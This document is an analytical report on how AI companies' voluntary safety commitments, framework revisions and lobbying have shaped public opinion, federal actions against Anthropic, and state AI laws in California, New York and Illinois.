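Even officials who are not misled by a company's promise may have a reason to delay regulation. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, model a contest in which a company may regulate itself, activists may boycott it and a government may regulate it. They find that the possibility of self-regulation saves the government administrative costs but causes delay. The contest is a war of attrition, in which each side holds out, hoping another will give way.

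Waiting for a company to fix a problem itself can cost the public more than regulating would. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule would cost the government $20 million to write and enforce, and would prevent $5 million of harm a month. If officials expect the company to fix the problem within three months, they expect waiting to cause $15 million of harm, which is less than the cost of the rule. But the company profits from each month it delays. If it takes eight months, the harm reaches $40 million, twice the cost of the rule.

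In the model, who gains from voluntary action depends on whether the government is likely to act. When it isn't, companies regulate themselves to prevent or end boycotts, which helps activists and hurts companies. When it is, companies regulate themselves to prevent government rules, which helps companies and hurts activists. AI developers face few effective boycotts but have faced active legislatures in California and Europe, so the second case describes them better, at least in those places. By the same reasoning, a promise made where no law is likely is poor evidence that a company is trying to forestall one.

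Self-regulation can also backfire on the company. Dana and Nadler cite work by the economists Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell, in which a regulator with discretion over how strictly to enforce a rule may demand more from a company whose voluntary efforts have shown that it can comply. A cautious company would then keep quiet about what it can do. In Denicolò's model, by contrast, the leader overcomplies because it expects the government to impose the same rule on its rival. Which prediction fits depends on whether the stricter demands apply to the whole industry or only to the company that volunteered.

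### What the public thinks about AI promises

No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI companies' promises reduce support for AI law. The closest is *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment in which people in seven countries compared proposed sets of AI rules with different features. On average, respondents preferred safety to innovation and government authority to private authority. However, respondents in Brazil slightly favoured self-regulation by technology firms, while those in India and South Africa had no clear preference. For AI in the workplace, respondents overall did not clearly prefer either kind of authority.

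American polls have had similar results. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that voters preferred required review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. The institute campaigns on AI policy, and the wording of such questions can affect the answers a lot. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) asked 1,690 adults why AI companies propose regulations. About 43% thought the proposals were designed mainly to benefit the companies, 9% mainly to protect the public, and 15% to do both equally. A third were unsure.

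These polls show that three years of voluntary commitments did not persuade most Americans to leave AI safety to the companies. They don't show whether support for AI laws would have been higher without the commitments, which many respondents had probably never heard of.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect trained models from theft and reward outsiders who found flaws. They also promised to help people identify AI-generated content, publish reports on what their models could do, study risks to society and apply AI to major social problems. They said they intended to keep these promises until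 regulations covering the same issues came into force.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence from each of the 16 companies up to the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%. The average score was a little over half.

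Companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, averaging 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme to detect threats from its own staff. The researchers found evidence of only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, sharing non-public information with the government. They found no company that had met the promise to help citizens understand the technology.

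A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so it doesn't prove that a company broke a promise. The companies had committed to publishing information on only one of the eight subjects, and they have good reasons to keep security measures private. The scores can also be too high. Fourteen companies received full scores for marking AI-generated sound and images, but many of them didn't make models that produce either.

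It is even harder to tell whether the commitments changed what companies did. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, but Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since reporting capabilities is also good advertising. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, scored 74% on average, against 41% for the other companies. The companies that signed first also scored higher than later signers, and the researchers suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

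Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported similar shortcomings, but several interviewees still considered the commitments a good first step. They argued that voluntary promises are quicker to arrange than legislation and let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules. This supports Amodei's view that company practice can prepare the way for law. The commitments formally remained in place after the Trump administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI in 2025, but nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept them.

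### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and four joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) describes the signatories as leading AI organisations. Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, was not a signatory.

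The Seoul commitments were more demanding than the White House ones. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a safety framework stating which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that threshold. Each also agreed not to develop or release a model if its safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold. The companies were to publish their frameworks before a summit in France in early 2025.

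METR counted twelve published frameworks among the twenty signatories. An undated list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* named six companies that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Some of the six may have published frameworks since. IBM had summarised its existing practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

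A company can also publish a weak framework. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and five co-authors scored twelve of these documents. Anthropic's scored highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 51%, so competitors had already promised many of the improvements the researchers wanted.

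Those scores measure what the frameworks commit companies to, while the White House scores measure evidence that companies kept their commitments, so Anthropic's 80% and 34% are compatible. A study of compliance alone would favour companies that make undemanding promises, which are easier to keep.

Malhotra and colleagues found that voluntary action reduced support for regulation most when the whole industry took part, and AI companies have not come close to that. Many signed voluntary commitments, but some important ones did not, and those that signed have followed through unevenly. California's legislature cited inconsistent reporting by developers as a reason for SB 53. Uneven compliance can therefore help bring about a law, but legislators who look only at who signed may still conclude that the industry is handling the problem itself.

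### How companies have rewritten their frameworks

A company can also revise a commitment instead of breaking it. In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the original promise to pause on its own whenever its safety measures fell behind. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. It was also stricter in some respects, since it added regular public reports on the risks of the company's models.

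*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that outside observers saw the revision as a significant weakening, and that Anthropic made it without consulting affected people, safety researchers or governments. It adds that once one developer lowers its standards, market pressure pushes the others to follow.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the level of risk had changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly. In the same revision, it removed persuasion from the list of severe risks that the framework tracks, saying it would handle that risk through other policies. By contrast, Google DeepMind added a danger threshold in September 2025 for models that people could misuse to manipulate others.

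Two developers with similar models reached opposite conclusions about whether manipulation belonged in their voluntary frameworks, and neither needed anyone's approval. Either may have been right, but the difference shows how much discretion such frameworks leave to developers.

Anthropic's revision fits both the company's own argument for SB 53, that competition weakens promises, and its critics' distrust of promises that become burdensome to keep. Another possible explanation comes from Egorov and Harstad's model, in which companies do less voluntarily once they no longer fear regulation. The federal government's retreat from AI rules in 2025 fits that explanation, but states were passing new laws over the same period, so developers still faced the threat of regulation.

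### What changes when the promise has legal force

The leading firm in Denicolò's model is convincing because it pays for the cleaner method immediately. A developer that promises to delay a dangerous model gives up nothing until such a model exists, and it can change the promise before then.

Suppose keeping a promise to delay would cost a developer $3 billion, while rewriting the promise would cost it $200 million in lost trust and departing staff. If the developer cares only about money, it will rewrite the promise, so making the promise risks at most $200 million. A company that never intended to delay could make the same promise, so outsiders can't tell from the promise whether a company intends to keep it. An actual delay is better evidence, although outsiders still have to trust the company's account of why it waited.

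SB 53 makes a promise in a published framework more informative, because California's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. In the example, the maximum fine for one violation would raise the cost of breaking the promise from $200 million to $201 million, which would hardly affect the company's decision. An official investigation might matter more, since it could reveal what the company knew and damage its reputation with customers and investors.

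The developer can still get out of the promise by changing its framework. It has 30 days to publish the new version, so the public might learn of the change only after the company has acted on it.

Making commitments legally enforceable also gives companies a reason to promise less. Exact thresholds and deadlines are easier to enforce than a commitment to "appropriate" safeguards, so the company that commits to the most exposes itself to the most enforcement, which is a version of the problem Lyon and Maxwell describe. Anthropic already keeps its legally required framework separate from its voluntary policy. If other developers do the same, the frameworks they publish under the law will probably become vaguer. Researchers could check this by scoring how specific each new version is compared with the previous one.

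California's law has applied since January 2026, so the state is the first place to look for enforcement. It is unclear whether the attorney general has investigated any developer for breaking its own framework, and such investigations can stay confidential until the state files a case. Proving a breach may be difficult. When two members of Wang's team independently judged whether companies had met the White House commitments, they disagreed on about a quarter of the answers, partly because the commitments were loosely worded.

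## Whether a reputation for safety brings influence

People who say that a careful company earns a "seat at the table" often conflate access, credibility and influence. A company has access when officials meet it or invite it to testify, credibility when they accept what it tells them, and influence when it changes a law or decision. It can have one without the others. A committee may call in a chief executive to criticise him, and a minister may trust a company's test results but still reject the rule it recommends.

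### Which companies get a hearing

Werner (2015), in *Gaining Access by Doing Good*, argued that policymakers use a company's reputation as a shortcut when deciding whom to listen to. He followed the large American companies in the S&P 500 over 11 years, measuring access by testimony before Congress and reputation by outside ratings of how responsibly each company behaved. Companies with better reputations got more access, though the strength of the effect depended on how politically active the company already was and on the policymakers' party. His data also covered the companies' finances, so the result probably isn't just due to rich companies having both better ratings and more invitations.

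In Britain, too, companies with higher environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings had more access to policymakers, although the effect differed between Parliament and the ministries. *In Good Company?*, by Kollman and Favotto, measured access by counting how often companies in the FTSE 350, an index of large firms listed in London, met ministry officials or gave invited testimony to parliamentary committees between 2010 and 2017. *Is Virtue its Own Reward?*, a related paper by Favotto, Kollman and McMillan, found that the effect of controversies also depended on whether a company was approaching Parliament or a ministry.

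A damaged reputation can also reduce a company's access to government. In *Business, Boycotts, and Backroom Politics*, Werner described to Brooks a study of 203 consumer boycotts that he conducted with his colleague Mae McDonnell. Politicians rejected more donations from the boycotted companies, which also testified less and won fewer government contracts. The companies then moved to less visible methods, such as lobbying and personal donations by their chief executives.

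None of these studies measured a reputation for AI safety, and companies may build their reputations partly to gain political influence. Liu, Wei and Zhang (2023), in *Corporate Lobbying and ESG Reports*, examined American companies from 1999 to 2017 and found that they were more likely to publish an ESG report when lobbying. The average chance of publishing one in a given year was 42% for companies that lobbied and 33% for those that didn't. The researchers stress that this is an association. But if companies advertise their good conduct when they want something from Congress, some of the access that seems to come from reputation may come from the lobbying.

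Investors seem to value access to lawmakers. Walton College's *How Investors React to Congressional Testimony* describes a study of 622 testimonies by representatives of Fortune 500 companies between 2004 and 2014, which found that investors responded favourably. The response was stronger when the witness was senior or the testimony was long. These reactions show what investors expect testimony to achieve, though their expectations may be wrong.

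### Access without belief

Officials sometimes invite companies whose claims they doubt. *What CSR means to policymakers and how this effects firms’ political access* summarises a study based on 43 interviews with European Commission officials, members of the European Parliament and outsiders such as campaign groups. Scepticism about corporate social responsibility (CSR) came up in every interview. One Commission official said companies could claim almost anything about it and that "mostly it is just a lot of reporting".

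Many of these officials still needed information from companies. Members of Parliament criticised companies in public but met privately, in small groups, with those that had worked successfully with campaign groups. Commission officials in the policy departments decided that responsibility could count if someone could measure and verify it, and companies with good data then led the discussion. Officials whose work had little to do with companies stayed sceptical and rarely met them.

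If officials who deal with AI behave similarly, a published safety framework will give a developer less influence than test results or the cooperation of a respected outsider. Developers will then have a political reason, as well as any safety reason, to give independent evaluators access. A developer's presence at a meeting will also be weak evidence that anyone there believes what it says.

### What lawmakers cannot check

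Legislators already depend on developers for technical knowledge. They need this help most with unreleased models, because only the developer and the people it gives access to can test them.

Suppose a developer runs ten tests for dangerous abilities, and three give alarming results. It can tell legislators about only those three if it wants a law that requires testing, or only the other seven if it is fighting a licensing law, and everything it says will be accurate. Unless legislators know that there were ten tests, they have no reason to ask for the rest. If they do know, they can ask, and can treat a refusal as a bad sign.

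Chemical companies have used safety information in this way. In 2002 Syngenta sued the US Environmental Protection Agency for failing to ban a pesticide that Syngenta had patented and had once been the only company to sell. *For Safety or Profit?* (Perlman, 2020) explains why a company might do this. When a patent expires, cheap generic copies appear. A ban on the old product removes the copies and makes room for the company's newer, patented one.

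In a hypothetical case, an old pesticide might earn its inventor $2 million a year because generic producers have taken most of the sales. If a ban would move enough farmers to the inventor's new product to earn it another $10 million a year, the inventor would gain a net $8 million a year. It can encourage the ban without falsifying any study, by submitting every unfavourable study of the old product and declining to pay for new ones that might clear it.

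Perlman tested the theory on changes American regulators made between 1996 and 2015 to the amount of pesticide residue allowed on food. Princeton SPIA's *Pesticide Companies Leverage Regulations for Financial Gains* (2019) reports that companies' financial interests explained a significant part of the changes, even after she accounted for each pesticide's main safety characteristics. She also found petitions in which companies asked for stricter limits on their own less profitable products. Perlman's later book chapter, *How Precaution Begets Bias* (2023), shows that innovative companies had been a major force behind the rules that made regulators re-examine old pesticides, while generic producers stood to lose from those rules.

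As with DuPont and the ozone layer, the public may still have benefited. But a regulator can follow the science faithfully and reach the outcome a company wanted, because the company chose which research to provide.

Open-weight models are the closest AI equivalent of generics, but outsiders can test them, so a closed developer has little private information about their dangers. It knows far more than outsiders about its own unreleased models, but disclosing alarming evidence about those could lead regulators to restrict its own products. The companies Perlman studied, by contrast, had already moved on from the products they asked regulators to restrict.

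The federal government has also begun to gather its own information. By June 2026, according to CSIS, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their models before release. Government testers could now contradict a developer that exaggerates or hides a danger, at least if they see the same model. State legislators would benefit only if someone shared the results with them.

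### Who brings evidence to federal agencies

A federal agency normally has to invite and consider public comments before it issues a rule. Some scholars fear that companies use this process to overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) tested a version of this fear by examining what commenters cite.

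The researchers found 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, from ten agencies, that had led to some government response. These had drawn 13,698 comments, of which 2,664 remained after the researchers removed very short comments, copies from mass campaigns and unusable files. They used a language model to identify the sources each comment cited, and about 80% of the citations it identified matched ones they had labelled by hand. They then compared commenters, adjusting for comment length.

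A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. The table shows how other commenters compared with businesses, which are set at 1.

| | All sources | Research articles |
|---|---|---|
| **Universities** | 2.4 | about 8 |
| **Civil society groups** | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| **Government bodies** | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| **Trade associations and coalitions** | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| **Individuals** | 0.6 | 0.6 |

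Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, which suggests that companies leave some of the legal argument to the groups that represent them. Businesses were no more likely than others to cite their own work. Thirty-eight organisations made 55% of all self-citations, and civil society groups were the most common type among them. However, 64% of the businesses' own research that they cited had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities.

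Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea that industry captures regulators through superior information. That is a fair reading of the comments, but a citation count is a poor measure of what a frontier developer knows. A developer can describe the results of its own tests without citing anything, and the regulator may have no other source for them. The websites that businesses cited could include technical reports as well as marketing. The business group also includes every kind of company that commented, so its average is weak evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI.

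The study doesn't measure what regulators did with the evidence, since many of the 40 proposals have not produced a rule. Tran and colleagues review earlier research on other fields, where the findings are mixed. Jason and Susan Webb Yackee, among others, found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups, apparently to protect their decisions in court.

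### The Pentagon's ban

Anthropic's dealings with the Trump administration in 2026 are hard to reconcile with the idea that a reputation for safety brings influence. At the start of the year, the company had an unusually strong position in the military. Until recently, it supplied the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

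The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered military contractors to end all commercial activity with it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). He wrote that the military would not be hostage to the "ideological whims of Big Tech" and gave the company six months to hand its work to another provider.

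Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) noted that the government usually reserves this penalty for companies from hostile countries, such as Huawei. Toropin (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the Pentagon made the designation official on 5 March. Amodei said Anthropic would challenge it in court. He also described it as narrower than Hegseth's order, telling customers that contractors could still use Claude in projects unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the German broadcaster DW.

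The military's reliance on Claude did not protect Anthropic, although it may explain the six-month handover. The episode probably did more for the company's credibility than its published policies had, because it lost government business by keeping its promise. But officials who wanted the promise dropped had no reason to reward Anthropic for keeping it.

### The June export-control order

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on AI models unprecedented. Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers, probably because it had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, according to the law firm Greenberg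 Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

The government did not publish the order (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, 2026), so outsiders know little about the reasons for it. The Standing, an anonymous online tracker, reports in *Commerce Department forces Anthropic to disable two AI models* (2026) that officials believed someone had found a way to *jailbreak* Fable 5, which means getting it to ignore its safeguards. The letter reportedly gave no details.

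Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. He cited an evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands. Anthropic restored access the next day.

### Whether Anthropic's warnings caused these measures

One explanation for both episodes is that Anthropic kept describing its products as dangerous, and the government predictably treated them that way.

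This explains little about the Pentagon's ban. The dispute was over what the military could do with Claude, and the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions. If Anthropic's warnings about dangerous AI had persuaded Hegseth, he would have had more reason to keep the limits. The company's safety commitments did matter, since the quarrel was over the two limits. But any supplier that refused the same demand might have faced pressure, even if it had never warned about AI. Another possibility is that the threat was meant to make Anthropic give in. Axios reported that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, was on the phone offering the company a deal around the time of the announcement.

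The warnings are a better explanation for the June order. In April Anthropic had restricted the release of Mythos, and CSIS writes that the model's reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities led the White House to consider reviewing models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, spoke of releasing models only after they had been proved safe. The administration had opposed AI regulation from the start, so Anthropic's account of its own model seems to have changed some officials' minds. Even so, the executive order of 2 June created only a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access, which is much weaker than the review officials had considered. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026) places the order ten days before the directive.

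The timing suggests that the warnings were not the immediate cause of the controls. Anthropic described the danger in April and kept the model from the public, but officials did not impose controls until June, after the company had released Fable 5 and someone had reportedly found a way around its safeguards. The warnings may still explain why a jailbreak alarmed officials so much.

The models' abilities could have caused the same alarm even if Anthropic had said nothing. The government had an agreement to test the company's models, and hackers and security researchers would have discovered much of what Fable 5 could do once they had access to it. Saying nothing might only have delayed the government's reaction.

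Hostility towards Anthropic may also explain the June order. Sacks had accused the company of fear-mongering the previous October, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it in February. The order named only Anthropic's models, even though researchers have found jailbreaks for many developers' systems. But it left Anthropic's other models alone, and Lutnick lifted it after less than three weeks, when the safeguards had improved. An administration that mainly wanted to punish the company could have kept the controls. Publishing the letter and the evaluation behind its withdrawal would help to settle the question, as would evidence of how officials treated equally capable models from other developers.

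Whatever the cause, Anthropic got an unpublished order that applied to one company instead of the mandatory testing under published rules it had asked for. Officials can believe a company's warning without adopting the policy it recommends.

A reputation can also help a company with some politicians and hurt it with others. Ipsos' *The importance of ESG to MPs and Business Journalists* found that ESG performance was central to how Labour members of the British Parliament judged a company, while Conservatives gave more weight to other things. Disney angered Florida's governor by criticising a state law on discussing LGBTQ+ issues in schools, and Werner told Brooks in *Business Activism Brings Benefits and Blowback* that the company was probably a little worse off as a result.

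Anthropic had a warmer reception from California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, than from the Republican White House. According to a headline on the page of Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Newsom's office was promoting a "partnership" with the company. The arrangement included a 50% discount on Claude for state agencies and local governments, which may have contributed as much to the welcome as Anthropic's safety record.

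## What company positions did to state laws in the United States

To show that a company changed a bill, someone has to find out what the company asked for and check whether the text changed to match after the request. It also helps to know how the sponsor explained the change, who else wanted it, and whether legislators may have been responding to something else, such as a governor's veto threat or pressure from Washington.

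Suppose a company asks for ten changes and legislators make six of them. If start-ups and universities had already asked for four of the six, the company's request is the obvious explanation for only the other two.

This method misses some influence. A sponsor who expects a company to object may leave a provision out of the first draft, so there is no request and no deletion to find. The method can also exaggerate influence, since a company that knows a change is coming can ask for it and then claim credit.

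### SB 1047 and Anthropic's requests

California's SB 1047 is the best-documented case. Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required developers to write a safety protocol before training, be able to shut the model down completely and hire an outside auditor every year. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. It also required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

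Companies that had made voluntary commitments did not necessarily want a state to enforce them. Senator Scott Wiener said his California AI bill "codifies commitments" the largest companies had already made (Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*). Yet Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

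Anthropic at first declined to support the bill. In a letter of 23 July 2024 to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) proposed that the state require developers to publish a safety protocol but let them decide what it contained. Under this proposal, the state could act before any harm occurred only if a company failed to publish or follow its protocol, made false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a company would share liability if its protocol had fallen short of best practice and that failure had contributed to the harm, even if someone else had misused the model.

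Anthropic argued that the science was too young for officials to set detailed standards. When the company first applied its own policy to a product launch, many parts turned out to be ambiguous. The proposal also suited Anthropic commercially because the company would have kept control of its own safeguards, although its liability after a disaster could have been very large.

Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the bill that the legislature passed two weeks later.

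| Anthropic's request | SB 1047 as passed |
|---|---|
| **Drop the planned Frontier Model Division** | Granted, but an existing agency took over its main duties, with a nine-member board |
| **Drop uniform pricing rules for computing power and models** | Granted |
| **Drop references to perjury** | Granted |
| **Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the new division** | Granted, with a copy for the attorney general |
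| **Consider the protocol's quality when judging whether a developer took reasonable care** | Granted |
| **Limit enforcement before harm occurs** | Partly granted: fines required harm or an imminent threat, but the attorney general could seek court orders earlier |
| **Exempt anyone who retrains a model for less than $10 million or 10% of its original cost, whichever is greater** | Partly granted: the $10 million exemption only |
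| **Allow 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours** | Refused |
| **Drop identity checks on cloud customers** | Refused |
| **Protect whistleblowers only when they report false statements or breaches of the protocol** | Refused |
| **Drop "other grave harms" from the definition of critical harm** | Refused |

Anthropic got five of these eleven requests, part of two more and none of the other four. The company described the result as halfway between its version and the original. This count gives every request equal weight, but the limit on fines probably mattered more than the reference to perjury.

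TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* quotes Wiener, the bill's sponsor, as saying that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" from the company, though not everything it wanted. Together with Anthropic's dated request and the matching changes three weeks later, his account is strong evidence that the company changed the bill, mostly by making it less demanding.

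Others besides Anthropic also sought changes to SB 1047. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin attributed the removal of the pricing rules to feedback from start-ups and larger companies, and credited industry, academic and open-source groups with contributing to the amendments as a whole. At the time, Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, and presenting the changes as a broad compromise helped his side. The amendments also included measures that Anthropic disliked, such as binding state rules for auditors.

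One of the refused requests was to remove the identity checks required of companies that rent out computing power. This would have helped two such companies, Amazon and Google, which had both invested in Anthropic. Anthropic's stated reason was that the checks duplicated federal requirements.

### The opposition and the veto

Anthropic had predicted that a leaner bill would win wider support. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this. The same day, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener opposing the bill.

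OpenAI mainly objected that frontier models raise national security questions, which federal agencies have the expertise to handle. Amending the California bill could not have resolved this objection. OpenAI also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave the state, and it cited opposition from members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had already told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment.

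The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. OpenAI got the outcome it wanted, but Newsom (2024) rejected its central argument, writing in his veto message that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, without considering whether anyone used them in risky settings. He argued that smaller models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

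Newsom shared OpenAI's concern for the state's industry and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Politico reported that he vetoed the bill partly at the urging of OpenAI's lobbyists. Comparing OpenAI's letter with the veto message can't establish whether the lobbying influenced him, because a governor's published reasons may not be the ones that led to the veto.

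A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which also leaves out smaller models and places its main duties on only a few companies. This casts some doubt on whether the focus on large models was his main objection to SB 1047. He more likely thought the bill demanded too much of the companies it covered. The two decisions can still be consistent, since a disclosure law like SB 53 does less damage than a strict one if it covers the wrong models.

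### SB 53 and the missing audit

Wiener's second bill was much less demanding from the start. It had passed the Senate 37 to 0 by the time the California State Assembly published an analysis of it in July 2025. The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, while the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it.

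SB 53 gave Anthropic several things that legislators had refused it in 2024. Developers have 15 days to report most incidents, they choose what their frameworks contain, and cloud companies have no duty to identify customers. But the law leaves out the special liability rule for catastrophes, which Anthropic had called "the core of the proposal" in its 2024 letter and had offered in return for these lighter duties.

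In 2024, Anthropic warned Newsom that transparency alone could let companies announce very weak safety practices and face only "the very soft incentive of public disapproval". SB 53 adds fines for companies that break their own frameworks, but a company with a weak framework can easily comply with it.

The resemblance between SB 53 and the earlier letter is weaker evidence of company influence than the August 2024 amendments. More than a year had passed, and the resemblance had other possible explanations. Newsom's expert group had recommended transparency and incident reporting, and Wiener needed the signature of Newsom, who had vetoed his previous bill. If companies did shape SB 53, they may have done so mainly by helping to defeat that earlier bill.

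The audit requirement shows how hard it is to trace a change to its source when there is no public request for it. In July 2025 the Assembly's privacy committee added yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow. It also added a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare start-ups. By September the bill no longer required audits, and the threshold had risen to $500 million. A late analysis by the California Legislature lists other changes, including a ban on local rules for frontier models. Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of the risks from models they use internally, and would instead send confidential summaries to the state.

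The San Francisco Public Press tried to find out who had asked for the late changes. Wiener's communications director said the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions. Anthropic had given technical help, and Wiener had talked to TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies. Wiener said he couldn't remember many of the details, and his staff declined to say who had been involved in particular edits.

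This evidence is not enough to credit or blame Anthropic for removing the audits, but the company's endorsement on 8 September shows that it accepted their removal. The endorsement mentioned the confidential summaries, so Anthropic had probably seen the late text, and its suggestions for improving the law did not include audits.

Calvin, by then at Encode, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane agree that OpenAI influenced SB 53, but both may overstate how much. Lehane, as a lobbyist, benefits from looking effective, and Encode, which sponsored the bill, has reason to blame a powerful opponent for the compromises in it.

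### How New York's law came to resemble California's

New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only in December, after negotiating changes. New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will amend it the following year, as happened with this act.

CSIS found that the final law had lost several provisions from earlier versions:

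- a ban on deploying models whose risks were too high;
- mandatory evaluation by an outside party;
- protection for whistleblowers;
- coverage of certain cheaper models trained on the outputs of larger ones.

Some changes also made the bill broader. The final law added the risk that developers lose control of a model, and it lowered the number of deaths that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to 50. California had made both changes first. Copying California therefore explains the additions as well as most of the losses, while an effort by companies to weaken the bill at every point would explain only the losses.

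OpenAI had wanted New York to match California. Calvin told Politico that the company had pressed Hochul to do so, and *The State AI Law War* (Tokmakov, 2026) gives the same account. The audits were removed after months of negotiation with "heavy industry influence", according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). The evidence that OpenAI influenced the RAISE Act is therefore fairly good, though it comes more from other people's descriptions than from a published request like Anthropic's.

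Hochul also had her own reasons to copy California's law. In December 2025, the month she signed the bill, President Trump issued an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. A law close to California's would attract less attention than a stricter one, and New York would have an ally if the federal government sued. Hochul could have chosen the same text even if OpenAI had never contacted her.

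New York's law also does not fully match California's. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and it has no whistleblower protection of its own for these companies' employees.

Companies and their executives can also influence legislators by spending on elections. Politico reported that by May 2026 a network of political groups partly funded by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had spent well over $1 million against the main sponsor of the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. Groups backed by Meta and Google had spent $10.7 million on ten California legislative races. This money may affect future bills most, because legislators elsewhere can see that sponsoring a strict bill might draw similar spending against them.

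### Audits in Illinois

Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315. The bill passed the House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and Anthropic's representatives attended the signing in July.

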